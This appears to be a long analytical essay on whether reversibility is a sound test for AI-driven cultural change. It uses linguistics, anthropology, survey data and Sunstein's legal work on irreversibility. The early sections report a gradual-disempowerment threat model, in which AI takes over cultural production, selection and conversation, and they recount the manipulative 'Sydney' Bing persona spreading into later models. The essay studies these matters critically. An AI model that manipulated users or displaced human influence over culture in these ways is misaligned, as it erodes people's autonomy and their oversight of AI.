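# The objection that all cultural change is irreversible, and that reversibility is therefore the wrong test

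## The fear about AI-made culture and the objection to it

Culture consists of the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people learn from one another. AI systems now write, draw, recommend and converse, so people learn part of their culture from machines, and some researchers fear that the resulting changes could be impossible to undo. One objection to this fear is that all cultural change is irreversible. A critic who raises it points out that no culture has ever gone back to what it was, with or without AI, and infers that "could we undo this?" is the wrong question. The critic would rather ask whether the people who live through a change had a say in it, approve of it, or can still alter their culture afterwards.

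The dispute matters in practice because irreversibility is a common reason for special caution. The reversibility test is the rule that a cultural change deserves special caution if people could not undo it. If the critic is right that all cultural change is irreversible, a regulator who applied the test consistently would have to treat every new genre, idiom and moral opinion as a hazard.

### How AI could take culture out of human hands

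Much of the recent writing on the subject starts from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, in contrast to stories in which an AI system seizes power abruptly. They argue that people keep large social systems roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, and exists because the systems cannot run without people. For example, an economy that needs workers has to keep them alive and more or less willing to work, even where nobody designed it to.

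Culture has had an implicit safeguard of the same sort. Sahoo (2026) describes it in *Memetic Capture*, a paper that restates and extends the cultural argument using the terms of cultural evolution, the study of beliefs, practices and artefacts as variants that compete and get copied. A variant needs human hosts, so if it ruins the community that carries it, it tends to disappear along with that community. Sahoo calls this dependence a "weak but real guardrail". It is weak because it works only through the survival of communities. A custom can make people miserable for centuries, as slavery did, if enough people survive to pass it on.

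AI could remove the dependence at three points. Sahoo begins with production: once AI systems produce stories, images and music more cheaply than people do, and tailor them more closely to each consumer, human makers lose income and audience. The second point is selection. Recommendation systems already influence which songs, jokes and opinions reach whom, and the more curating people hand over to them, the less human taste determines what spreads. Sahoo gives most weight to participation, the conversations in which people form, test and revise their values. When the friend, tutor, therapist or sparring partner in those conversations is an AI system, a value can circulate and change with much less human experience to check it. If AI systems took over all three, a cultural variant could flourish whether or not it benefited its human audience.

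According to Sahoo, Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger from the change in selection, because AI systems can generate and try out cultural variants far faster than societies can develop defences against the harmful ones.

Sahoo's small-scale illustration is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023. Within weeks the exchanges appeared in newspapers and on social media. By Sahoo's account, they entered the training text of later models; researchers could then readily prompt models from other vendors into similar behaviour. Sahoo describes this as a strain that spread through the training loop and not through humans. The case doesn't fully support that description, because people did a good deal of the spreading when users coaxed the persona out, reporters wrote about it and readers passed it on. The episode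 does illustrate how machine output can return to machine training through people.

Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hard to undo because it is hard to notice. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture shapes what they want, so a harmful drift may feel to them like a change of taste, which people seldom organise to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason. Economic, political and cultural losses reinforce one another, because economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts alter how people behave as buyers and citizens.

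From this, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could bring about an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". It matters a great deal for the objection that "effectively irreversible" describes the loss of human influence, not each change in what people sing, believe or find funny. People could change their music and manners every decade without losing influence over their culture, and in principle they could lose that influence completely while keeping all their customs.

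Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the loss would be irreversible. He complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who see what is happening and slow it by fighting back. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters bargained and struck for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička therefore expects trajectories to branch, and some to reverse, with different outcomes in different political systems. He concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His argument is also harder to apply to culture, because weavers knew they were losing their livelihoods, whereas people whose preferences have drifted may, as Sahoo points out, see nothing to resist. Jedlička thinks the feared change might well be reversible,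 while the objection discussed here holds that no cultural change is reversible and that this is no cause for alarm.

### Return to a prior state as a threshold

Some writers do use the reversibility test that the objection criticizes. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", a line past which remedies after the fact no longer suffice and regulators should require safeguards in advance. Regulators ordinarily wait for a harm to appear, investigate it, and then fine the offender or order a correction. This approach works only where a correction can repair the damage.

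A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions at once. First, intervention cannot restore the affected system to a state functionally equivalent to the one before the harm. Second, the harm alters trust, credibility or institutional standing across many decisions and settings. Third, it spreads through networks faster than any central authority can contain it. Product harms that someone can repair call for standard remedies, and irreversible but local ones call for strict liability. Systemic harms call for precautionary design, including human oversight that auditors can trace and records of where content came from. Job losses from automation that works as intended are left to economic policy.

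Synthetic misinformation is the closest of Duseja's cases to culture. People often keep relying on a false claim after hearing the correction, so corrections rarely restore the earlier distribution of beliefs in a large population. The test here is whether the culture, or part of it, returns to a past state. The critic can easily answer that beliefs in a large population shift all the time and are very unlikely to return to exactly the pattern of an earlier year, even without misinformation.

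Duseja's formal definition is more careful than that example. Under it, a harm is effectively irreversible when restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible "within governance-relevant time horizons". A public could count as restored if it became about as good as before at telling true claims from false ones, even if the claims it believed were all different. So the objection has much more force if a regulator compares the distribution of beliefs before and after than if the regulator compares how well the public judges claims.

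### The objection in steps

The economist Robin Hanson has supplied most of the factual material. In *ai fear is mostly fear of future*, he made three assumptions: humans are culturally very plastic; cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change; and those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon hold very different values from ours even if nobody built another AI system. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argued that descendants have always changed their norms despite their ancestors' disapproval, that ancestors would need unprecedented powers to stop them, and that AI may only make those changes happen sooner.

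Hanson writes about change but says little about reversibility, and he does not offer another test to replace it. He is concerned about where culture is heading, and he also argues in the second post that life outside work has been drifting into maladaptive habits.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, came closer to the inference in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. Nobody decided that farming should displace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies should follow. Garfinkel argued that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as strong competition or substantial random drift persists, so it is unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity lose control over its future. He suggested more specific worries, for instance that individuals might have unusually little influence over their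 own lives, or that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. He was writing about control, but his reasoning has the same form as the objection. A description that fits all of history cannot identify what would be new and bad about AI, so one should look for a description that can.

Neither of them states the whole objection about AI-made culture. Assembled from these parts, with the replacement tests added, it runs as follows:

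1. No culture ever returns to an earlier state.
2. Every cultural change is therefore irreversible.
3. A test that every change fails cannot tell dangerous changes from harmless ones.
4. We therefore need another test, such as legitimacy, endorsement or retained agency.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by a change could shape, refuse or redirect it as it came about. Endorsement is their approval of the change, whether before, during or after it. Retained agency is people's continuing ability to examine and change their culture, whatever state it is in.

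Step 1 is a factual claim about history, and its truth depends partly on how closely a culture must match an earlier state to count as having returned to it. Step 2 is a logical claim that follows from step 1 only if "irreversible" means "unable to return to an earlier state". Step 3 is also a logical claim, about what any test can do, and it resembles the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that every loss is irreversible.

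Step 4 is mostly moral. Choosing among the three replacements means deciding whether a cultural change should be judged by how it arrives, by what the people who live through it think of it, or by the freedom it leaves them. The step also assumes, without stating it, that some cultural changes are more dangerous than others and that we ought to find out which. Someone could accept the first three steps and stop there, concluding that cultural change as such never calls for special caution. Hanson leans somewhat toward this view when he says that, if he is right, thinking about AI in particular is less worthwhile than thinking about the future in general.

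### What "reversible" can mean

Everything in step 2 hangs on one word, and writers on AI and society use it in at least three ways.

Reversal can mean returning a culture to exactly its earlier state. Steps 1 and 2 require this sense.

Reversibility can mean that people could restore the features they care about without too much time, effort or loss. Jedlička has this sense in mind when he describes lock-in, the processes through which choices become difficult to reverse once established. His example is the width of railway track. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an Act of 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge to prevail over more than twenty incompatible rivals. Engineers could lay the track again at another width, but the money already spent and the need to connect with other lines make this difficult, and both obstacles can be larger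 or smaller.

Reversibility can also mean that people can still change their culture's course, whether or not the result resembles the past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains the most explicit version of this idea. It scores human influence in a given state of the world from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence), and separately estimates the probability that people will lose their agency permanently. Neither a low score nor a high estimated probability establishes an irreversible endpoint. Permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost their influence and that they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The "effectively irreversible" loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, whether relative or absolute, also concerns this kind of reversibility.

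A commenter replying to Garfinkel's post used the same idea to defend talk of losing control, arguing that humanity may never have controlled its future but may still have the potential to do so, and that misaligned AI could destroy that potential. The idea also raises a practical problem for Sahoo, who wants citizens' assemblies to set binding rules for cultural uses of AI but admits that a community might legitimately vote for uses that speed up its own disempowerment. The proposed framework would have to respect that vote while preserving the community's means to change its mind later, which Sahoo calls "a genuine tension without clean resolution".

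These senses of irreversibility can occur separately. A community that gives up its language for a neighbour's will not return to its earlier state, and reviving the language would take a great deal of effort. Yet its members may be as free as ever to decide what they read, teach and worship in the new one. If AI systems instead kept a community's language, songs and festivals exactly as they are today, its members could lose the ability to change their culture without there being any cultural change to reverse.

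## Whether cultures ever return to an earlier state

When critics claim that no culture ever returns to an earlier state, they can mean a whole culture or each of its features, such as a class system, a verb ending or an opinion about who should pay for pensions. Reasoning alone is enough to show that the claim is true of whole cultures. Whether single features revert has to be settled by evidence, and researchers have estimated how often or how fast some of them do.

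### Why whole cultures do not come back

Suppose a town gives up its dialect, festivals and religion for fifty years and then sets out to restore them. The townspeople remember the fifty years, or can read about them. Beliefs about the past are part of a culture, so the restored culture includes a belief the old one lacked, that these customs lapsed and were revived. That belief tends to change the customs too. A dancer who would once have joined in because everybody did now joins in to keep a tradition going, and may care far more about getting the steps right. If the townspeople had completely forgotten the interval, they would probably have forgotten the old customs too, and could not have restored them on purpose.

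The population has changed as well. Many of the adults who kept the old customs have died, and people who never lived with those customs have to learn them. Turnover need not prevent a return, because newcomers can in principle learn exactly what their predecessors knew. But learners cannot observe their teachers' knowledge directly. Haspelmath (1999), in *Why is grammaticalization irreversible?*, describes a common account of how languages pass between generations. Children hear their parents' speech but not the grammar behind it, so each child has to work out a grammar that would produce such speech. Two grammars can sometimes produce much the same sentences, and the child may settle on a different one from the parents'. Haspelmath doubts that this explains the changes he is most interested in, but accepts that it may produce others. People who revive a custom from books are worse placed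 than these children, because they may have no living teacher to correct them.

Even a custom that people copy perfectly can play a different role in their lives, because their circumstances have changed. A household that burned wood in 1700 had few other ways to keep warm. One that burns wood today has usually chosen it over gas or electricity, and its neighbours may regard the fire as a luxury or a nuisance.

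The argument that cultures never return to an earlier state depends mostly on memory, almost by definition. If a culture includes its beliefs about the past, it cannot return exactly to an earlier state while memories or records of the change survive. Some philosophers go further and hold that cultures are always changing, so there is no settled state to return to. The premise therefore holds for whole cultures, but only because it sets such a strict standard that one remembered interruption rules out a return, however much else is restored. Finding out how much people can restore requires looking at cases where they tried.

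### The revival of Hebrew

Hebrew is the usual example of a successful attempt to bring back part of an earlier culture. For many centuries Jews prayed and studied in Hebrew, but nobody grew up speaking it. From the late nineteenth century, campaigners such as Eliezer Ben-Yehuda worked to make it an everyday language, and Jewish settlers in Palestine adopted it. Millions of people now speak it as their mother tongue.

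In *Hybridity versus revivability* (2009), the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that people are unlikely to revive a language that nobody speaks any longer without mixing in their own mother tongues. The Hebrew revivalists had grown up with Yiddish, Russian, Polish and other languages. In an interview published by the Royal Over-Seas League, Zuckermann said that they wanted to reclaim the Hebrew of Isaiah but "couldn't lose their mother tongues". He calls the resulting language "Israeli" and classes it as a hybrid, both Semitic and Indo-European.

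Zuckermann's *Language Revival and Multiple Causation* describes two rival views of modern Hebrew. The traditional view is that it is the ancient Semitic language brought back into use, and the other is that it is Yiddish with a Hebrew vocabulary. The Yiddish scholar Dovid Katz accepts the idea that modern Hebrew is a hybrid, while the writer Hillel Halkin has attacked it.

The critic's premise does not depend on how this dispute about ancestry is resolved. Even if the traditional view is right and the modern language descends from ancient Hebrew alone, Israelis do not speak as Isaiah did. Zuckermann and Holzman (2014), in *Let my people know!*, report that most Israeli students master neither the content nor the language of the Hebrew Bible, although both are major aims of the school system. They blame teachers and officials for treating the biblical and modern languages as one. The students'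 trouble is good evidence of distance between the two languages but weaker evidence of mixed ancestry, since English speakers also struggle with Old English texts even though English was never revived.

Whether Hebrew "came back" depends on the feature in question. It regained native speakers after roughly 1,800 years without any, and Zuckermann (2012), in *Sleeping beauties awake*, calls it the most successful reclamation of a sleeping language so far, after more than 120 years of effort. But he also regards the language of Tel Aviv as very different from that of the Bible or the Mishnah, the first major written collection of Jewish oral traditions. If he is right, much of the old grammar did not return. Nor was anybody trying to restore the society in which people had first used it.

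### Estimating reversals from a family tree

Written history rarely covers enough societies for long enough for anyone to count how often a feature disappears and returns. For societies with few or no records, anthropologists estimate this using a method borrowed from biology. The method starts with a family tree of languages. Languages that share more inherited vocabulary probably separated more recently, so linguists can infer the order in which they branched. Researchers then assume that the societies speaking these languages split in the same order, and they note whether each society had the feature when observers first described it.

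If nine closely related societies have chiefs and a tenth, deep within the same branch, has none, the simplest explanation is that the tenth lost its chiefs. The alternative is that the other nine acquired chiefs separately. To turn this intuition into numbers, researchers assume that a society without the feature gains it at some rate *a*, and that a society with the feature loses it at some rate *b*. For a society that has the feature today, the chance of lacking it after a time *t* is then:

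*b* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*))

With invented rates of 0.1 gains and 0.3 losses per thousand years, a culture that has a trait has about a 25 percent chance of lacking it a thousand years later. If the loss rate is also 0.1, the chance is about 9 percent.

For any pair of rates, a computer can calculate the probability of the observed pattern across the tree by summing over all possible histories of the unseen ancestors. It then searches for the rates that make the pattern most probable. Researchers can also set the rate of loss to zero. If the model then fits far worse, the feature has very probably disappeared at least once. Nobody knows the true tree, so Bayesian versions of the method repeat the calculation over many plausible trees and give a range of rates.

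Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010), in *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia and the Pacific*, used the method on Austronesian societies, whose languages form a single family spread across the region's islands. They compared models of how societies move between levels of political complexity, roughly from small communities without a chief to states. In the best-fitting model, complexity both rises and falls, one small step at a time. Another model, which fit almost as well, also limits increases to small steps but allows both small and larger drops. The team concluded that large jumps in complexity had not occurred in these societies' history.

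A news report, *Societies evolve slowly, just like biological species* (2010), gives possible reasons for large drops and small increases. A big drop could happen if a society collapsed, or if a breakaway group founded a simpler colony elsewhere. Increases may be small because large institutions are hard to reorganise, or because human psychology suits life in small groups. *How Societies Slowly Rise—and Suddenly Fall* (Curry, 2011) puts sudden collapse in its headline. That goes a little beyond the results, since the model with sudden falls came second, and the two models fit the data almost equally well.

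Both models also include falls, however, and these matter most for the premise that all cultural change is irreversible. States and chiefdoms in the region gained layers of authority, but some also lost a layer and went back to a simpler arrangement. They returned to an earlier category, not to a particular earlier society. A kingdom that breaks up into chiefdoms has gone down one level, but it has not become the same chiefdoms that preceded it.

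### When one custom makes another harder to lose

How quickly a feature reverts can depend on what else is in the culture. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, Watts and colleagues (2016) tested the social control hypothesis, an old idea that human sacrifice stabilised class systems by making rulers' authority look legitimate. The people who ordered the killings generally had high status, and rulers often claimed descent from gods.

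The team examined 93 traditional Austronesian societies, which, as Popular Science's *Human Sacrifice May Have Helped Create Complex Societies* explains, suited the comparison because they ranged from tiny egalitarian communities to stratified states such as Hawaii. They recorded whether each society had practised human sacrifice, and sorted the societies by how easily people could change their social position. Forty of the 93 had practised it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* gives the breakdown:

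| Type of society | Share with evidence of human sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Highly stratified | 67 percent |
| Moderately stratified | 37 percent |
| Egalitarian | 25 percent |

These percentages alone cannot show whether stratification or sacrifice came first, and neighbouring societies might share both because they inherited them from a common ancestor. The tree helps with both problems. A society can have both features, either one, or neither, and the model can use a separate rate for each change between these four combinations. Researchers can then compare how readily stratification disappears in lineages with and without sacrifice. Watts and colleagues concluded that sacrifice made societies more likely to become highly stratified and less likely to revert to egalitarian arrangements.

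One weakness of the method is that it treats customs as inherited from parent societies, along with language, when societies also copy their neighbours. If three islands took up a ritual from a fourth, the tree may show three independent inventions, or one invention much earlier than the real one. Distance between islands limits such copying but does not prevent it, because people who settled the Pacific by boat could also travel between islands to trade and fight.

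The calculation also relies almost entirely on societies that survived long enough to be described. A society that lost its hierarchy and then died out or merged with a neighbour does not appear on the tree, so the estimated rate of reversal may be too low. Different histories of gain and loss can produce the same present-day pattern, and the standard model has to assume constant rates over thousands of years. A third factor, such as population size, could have encouraged both sacrifice and hierarchy. Scientific American warned against generalising too far from a study of this kind. The results are fairly strong evidence that political hierarchies have reverted, but weaker evidence about how often this happened or what prevented it.

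### Grammar, where change seldom runs backward

Grammar is a much better example for the critic. In grammaticalization, an ordinary word becomes a grammatical one and may eventually shrink to an ending. Latin *casa*, "house", became the French preposition *chez*, "at the home of". English *while* was a noun meaning "a period of time" before it became a conjunction. Haspelmath calls grammaticalization "overwhelmingly irreversible", because prepositions and tense endings do not turn back into ordinary nouns and verbs.

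Haspelmath allows a few exceptions in which a grammatical element becomes somewhat freer. The Old English genitive *-s* was an ending on a noun, but its modern descendant can follow a whole phrase, as in "the king of Spain's daughter". He guesses that 99 percent of all shifts between the ordinary and the grammatical go toward the grammatical. The linguist Frederick Newmeyer, who rejects the claim that change runs only one way, estimates that shifts toward the grammatical have happened at least ten times as often as the reverse, which would make up to one shift in eleven a reversal. Neither figure comes from a systematic count, so the two linguists' agreement that reversals are rare is more reliable than either estimate.

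*Degrammaticalization* (Norde 2009) presents the fullest case for the exceptions. Norde argues that grammatical change is reversible at every level, including meaning and sound, and that linguists therefore cannot rely on a one-way rule when they reconstruct earlier languages. But she agrees that reversals are rare, and finds that they usually consist of a single change. An ending may become a more loosely attached element, as the English genitive did, without going all the way back to the noun or verb that such elements often come from.

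In Haspelmath's explanation for the asymmetry, a speaker who wants attention says "by means of a hammer" where "with a hammer" would do. Other people copy the phrase, partly to be noticed and partly to fit in. If it expresses something people constantly need to say, it becomes very common, and listeners can predict it so well that speakers can slur it. With enough repetition, people use it automatically and it becomes an unremarkable piece of grammar. A speaker who wants attention then has to find a new phrase.

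To start the process in reverse, a speaker would have to use a grammatical word where people expect an ordinary one, for example by saying "with" to mean "tool". This would confuse listeners and gain the speaker nothing. Speakers are also barely conscious of their grammatical words, so the idea would hardly occur to them. Haspelmath compares this with the inflation of titles. A king can win loyalty by creating more Grand Dukes, which makes the title worth less, but no one gains by turning some of them back into ordinary Dukes. The comparison suggests that we should also expect one-way change outside language when each person who goes along with a change gains a little and nobody gains by being the first to go back.

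Whether a language returns to an earlier state depends on the scale at which one looks. It can return to an earlier type of grammar while hardly any of the original words return to their earlier uses. When a grammatical ending wears away, people still need to express what it expressed, so they recruit new words, which wear down in turn. Haspelmath, in *Revisiting the anasynthetic spiral*, notes that whole languages occasionally move from relying on endings to relying on separate words, or the other way round. He gives the Romance languages and Later Egyptian as examples, but thinks it unclear whether such wholesale shifts are common.

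Haspelmath also uses "irreversible" differently from the critic. He means that changes in one direction greatly outnumber changes in the other, and counterexamples can weaken that claim. If "irreversible" means that a language never becomes exactly what it was, even Norde's reversals are irreversible, because English did not return to an earlier form when its genitive ending became less tightly bound to the noun.

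### East German attitudes to the state

Opinions can change within a lifetime, so surveys can follow a reversal as it happens. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used the division of Germany as a natural experiment. The occupying powers drew the border for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on welfare. East Germans then lived under a Communist government for some 45 years before joining the West German political and economic system in 1990. West Germans could therefore serve as a comparison group for measuring whether life under Communism had changed East Germans' views, by how much, and how fast any change faded.

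In 1997 and 2002 the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care, and for the financial security of families. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (manuscript of June 2006) used the answers to compare East and West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. They counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision. In 1997 East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to give one of these answers. The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under Communism. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

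Over the next five years the gap shrank by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, depending on the question. At those rates, a gap of about 15 points would take roughly 11 to 35 years to close. Including the seven years that had already passed since reunification, the paper's estimate for full convergence was 20 to 40 years, or one to two generations, assuming a constant rate. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest came from older people dying and younger ones entering the survey.

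Part of the gap had little to do with Communist upbringing. The East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, so its residents had more to gain from state spending. "Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)" attributes about a quarter of the difference to this. Migration may also have contributed, because around three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. The paper argues that migration alone would not explain why many individual East Germans moved toward Western views after 1990.

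The gap between East and West Germans did not close at a steady rate. When the panel repeated its questions in 2017, the gap was smaller than in 1997 on every question, but most of the narrowing had happened by 2002, and it clearly continued only on unemployment. On security for the sick, East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely to favour the state, and the gap had closed by 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that pace it would take another 98 years to disappear. The equivalent figures were 144 years for old age and 208 for people needing care.

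Individuals had also largely stopped changing their minds. On unemployment, the East-West gap fell by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among people who answered in all three years. The late narrowing came mostly from one generation replacing another, and younger Germans had not fully converged either. Among those born in the 1990s, people with an East German parent leaned more toward the state than those without one, although the difference was statistically clear on only two of the five questions. The 98-year and 208-year figures are no more reliable as forecasts than the original 20 to 40 years, since they are also straight-line projections, this time from small differences. But they show how easily an early burst of reversal can make a change look more temporary than it is.

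It is also debatable what East Germans were returning to. No comparable survey records what people in the East thought before 1945, so researchers measure how far East German opinion is from West German opinion instead. But West Germans also became more favourable to state provision on all five questions between 1997 and 2017, so part of the convergence came from the West moving toward the East. Complete convergence would mean that the effect of the divided decades had faded, but not that anyone had returned to the opinions of 1945.

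Researchers do find reversals when they ask only whether people favour state pensions, or whether a society has chiefs. The rates differ widely. A gap in opinion can narrow noticeably in five years and then stall for fifteen, while a preposition almost never becomes a noun again. The critic could object that features never return exactly either. That is true if a "feature" includes the reasons East Germans hold an opinion, the memories they attach to it and the country in which they hold it. But a feature described that fully is close to a whole culture, and it was never in doubt that whole cultures do not return exactly.

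## Whether a test that every change fails is useless

Suppose the critic is right that every cultural change is irreversible, in the strict sense that no whole culture ever returns to an earlier state. The critic infers that reversibility is the wrong test. This inference is partly sound, because a yes-or-no test that gives the same answer in every case cannot help anyone decide which cases need attention.

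A made-up example shows why. A regulator believes that 10 of every 100 cultural changes are dangerous, and has a test that flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 17 flagged changes, 8 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 47 percent. If the test flags all 100 changes, a flag leaves the chance at 10 percent. In general, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by

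P(flag | dangerous) / P(flag | harmless)

When a test flags everything, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The same goes for one condition within a larger test. One of the three conditions in Duseja's baseline is that nobody can restore the affected system. If nobody could ever restore anything, every case would meet that condition, and the other two, the breadth and speed of the harm, would decide the result.

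However, this only shows that one yes-or-no question is useless. All buildings can burn, so a fire inspector learns nothing by asking whether a building can burn, but can still ask how fast a fire would spread. The critic's argument doesn't show that all cultural changes are equally hard to undo, or that the difficulty is unrelated to danger. To reject reversibility altogether, the critic also has to assume that "irreversible" means the same thing in the regulator's test as in the claim about history.

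### Sunstein's tennis player

Environmental lawyers have dealt with a similar problem, because many of their rules single out irreversible harm. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for instance, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) starts from the critic's observation that every loss is irreversible because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that working time is gone. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) extends the point to medicine and public health.

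In this sense, preventing a change is irreversible too. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people can never get the oil as early as they would have. A government that bans an AI companion for five years cannot later give people those five years with it. A regulator who applied the strict test evenly would have to be especially cautious about both the companion and the ban.

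Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and he does not conclude that lawyers should stop talking about irreversibility. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, it can remove the highway later, but it can never do anything else with the land that May. Any act is irreversible by definition if people describe it so narrowly that it consists of exactly what happened, when it happened.

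According to Sunstein, environmentalists use "irreversible" much more narrowly, roughly for large changes in environmental conditions that are permanent or nearly so. He suggests that there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible changes, only differences in how much they cost to reverse. People can often restore developed land, and even forests, if they pay enough, but they cannot bring back 200 people killed by air pollution.

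He also doesn't think irreversibility alone justifies special caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but it doesn't call for a precautionary principle. The change must also be for the worse, and large enough to matter. This supports the critic to some extent, since losing a piece of slang or a dance step is probably, in most cases, more like losing a wisdom tooth than losing a forest. It also suggests a weaker version of the reversibility test, in which the harder a harmful change would be to undo, the more caution it deserves. The fact that no culture ever returns exactly to an earlier state is not an objection to this version.

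### One change described three ways

Sunstein's point about description applies to culture. Imagine that over ten years most people in a country start letting AI systems write their personal letters, including apologies, love letters and condolences.

One could describe what changed as an exact state: who wrote to whom, in what words, and what readers believed about the sender. Nobody can restore that state, but nobody could restore it if everyone had switched to a new brand of pen either. This description therefore cannot explain why anyone would worry more about the AI system than about the pen.

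If one instead describes the change in terms of features that people valued, it might be fairly easy to reverse in one respect and hard in another. People may have valued being able to express grief or regret in their own words, and being able to take a letter as a sign that the sender had gone to some trouble. Schools might restore the writing skill within a few years if enough teachers still had it. Trust that a letter had taken effort might take much longer to return. As with Haspelmath's inflated titles, the first people to go back to writing their own letters would gain little as long as readers assumed that a machine had written them.

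It also matters whether people would accept a substitute. Sunstein has an economic conception of irreversibility, based on the value of keeping options open, and another that concerns things that differ in kind from any replacement. People who mourn an extinct species don't regard a sum of money as its equivalent. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls some losses irreparable because nothing people could do to restore the earlier situation would be enough. If the letter writers valued a particular regional style of condolence, an equally moving new style might not count as getting the old one back.

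Finally, one could describe the change by the choices it leaves open, such as whether people could still write their own letters, require senders to disclose the use of AI, or give up letters altogether. At first people might have more choices, because those who find writing difficult could send letters they were happy with. They would have fewer if nobody could teach letter writing any more, or if schools and courts accepted only machine-written documents. If neither happened, people might be as free as before to change how they write letters, even if the country never returned to its old ones.

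A description can also be too broad. If all that matters is that people communicate somehow, then hardly anything would count as irreversible.

The critic can reply that someone has to decide that trust matters and brands of pen do not, and that this value judgment, rather than reversibility, separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. The critic is partly right, because people cannot work out which features to value from facts about reversibility. But how hard a valued feature would be to restore is a separate question. If the letter writers valued skill and trust equally, and a regulator could protect only one, the regulator would have a reason to protect trust, since people could more easily recover the skill later.

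### Irreversibility in physics, medicine and economics

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he considers what kinds of things it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

The thermodynamic sense of "reversible" is the strictest. Schniewind explains it in *What Goes Up Must Come Down. . . But Is It Reversible?* with the example of a gas that expands and pushes a piston. The process is reversible only if both the gas and its surroundings can return to their initial states. The gas would also have to expand in infinitely small steps, so that it never noticeably left equilibrium. This would take forever, so every real process is irreversible.

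Physicists still find the concept useful, because they can measure how far a real process falls short of the ideal. For example, a heat engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases it at a lower temperature *T*₂ can convert at most this fraction of the heat into work:

1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

Only a perfectly reversible heat engine would reach the maximum efficiency, which is 50 percent for an engine operating between 600 and 300 kelvin. An engine that achieves 40 percent wastes less than one that achieves 20 percent, although both are irreversible.

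In medicine, people usually call damage irreversible when no treatment will restore the lost function. A surgeon can treat a cataract by replacing the clouded lens with an artificial one, which lets the patient see again even though the eye does not return to its earlier state. When glaucoma destroys part of the optic nerve, the lost sight does not come back. The medical sense is also partly evaluative, because it normally implies that the patient is worse off.

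Sunstein explains that in economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot recover its cost. A firm cannot recover money it spends on advertising. Office computers are partly irreversible investments, because they usually resell for much less than they cost. If a firm buys a computer for $1,000 and can resell it for $400, it cannot recover the other $600.

A critic who says that no culture returns to an earlier state is using "irreversible" in something like the thermodynamic sense. Regulators who worry about irreversible cultural change usually mean something closer to the medical or economic sense: whether people could recover something valuable, and how difficult or expensive that would be. The critic moves between these senses without showing that a change that is irreversible in the strict sense is also irreversible in the others. By the same reasoning, a doctor who told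 a patient that their hearing loss was irreversible would be saying nothing, because every process in the body is thermodynamically irreversible, even though the doctor would have answered the patient's question about whether they will hear again.

The critic also shifts from a neutral sense of "irreversible" to an evaluative one. Many harmless changes are irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, which implies nothing about harm. These cases do not show that a loss nobody can repair is harmless.

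The critic can fairly object to the wording of some tests. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed a "reversibility maxim" against disturbing an ecosystem in ways that would prevent it from being restored to its earlier state. Applied literally to culture, the maxim would forbid every change. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on what people mean by "reversible".

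### How environmental scientists use the word

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how natural scientists use both terms when writing about human-caused environmental changes. They read 996 articles in full. Of these, 91 used the terms substantively, for instance as a research criterion, and 74.7 percent of those 91 did not define them. Another 319 articles used the terms only in passing, and 38.1 percent of those included a warning.

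These results partly support the critic's suspicion that "irreversible" is often used to raise alarm. But an article can make its meaning fairly clear without defining the word, and more than half of the 91 articles gave a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia. The reviewers also acknowledge that specialists in a field may share an unstated definition, though readers from other fields would still need it stated.

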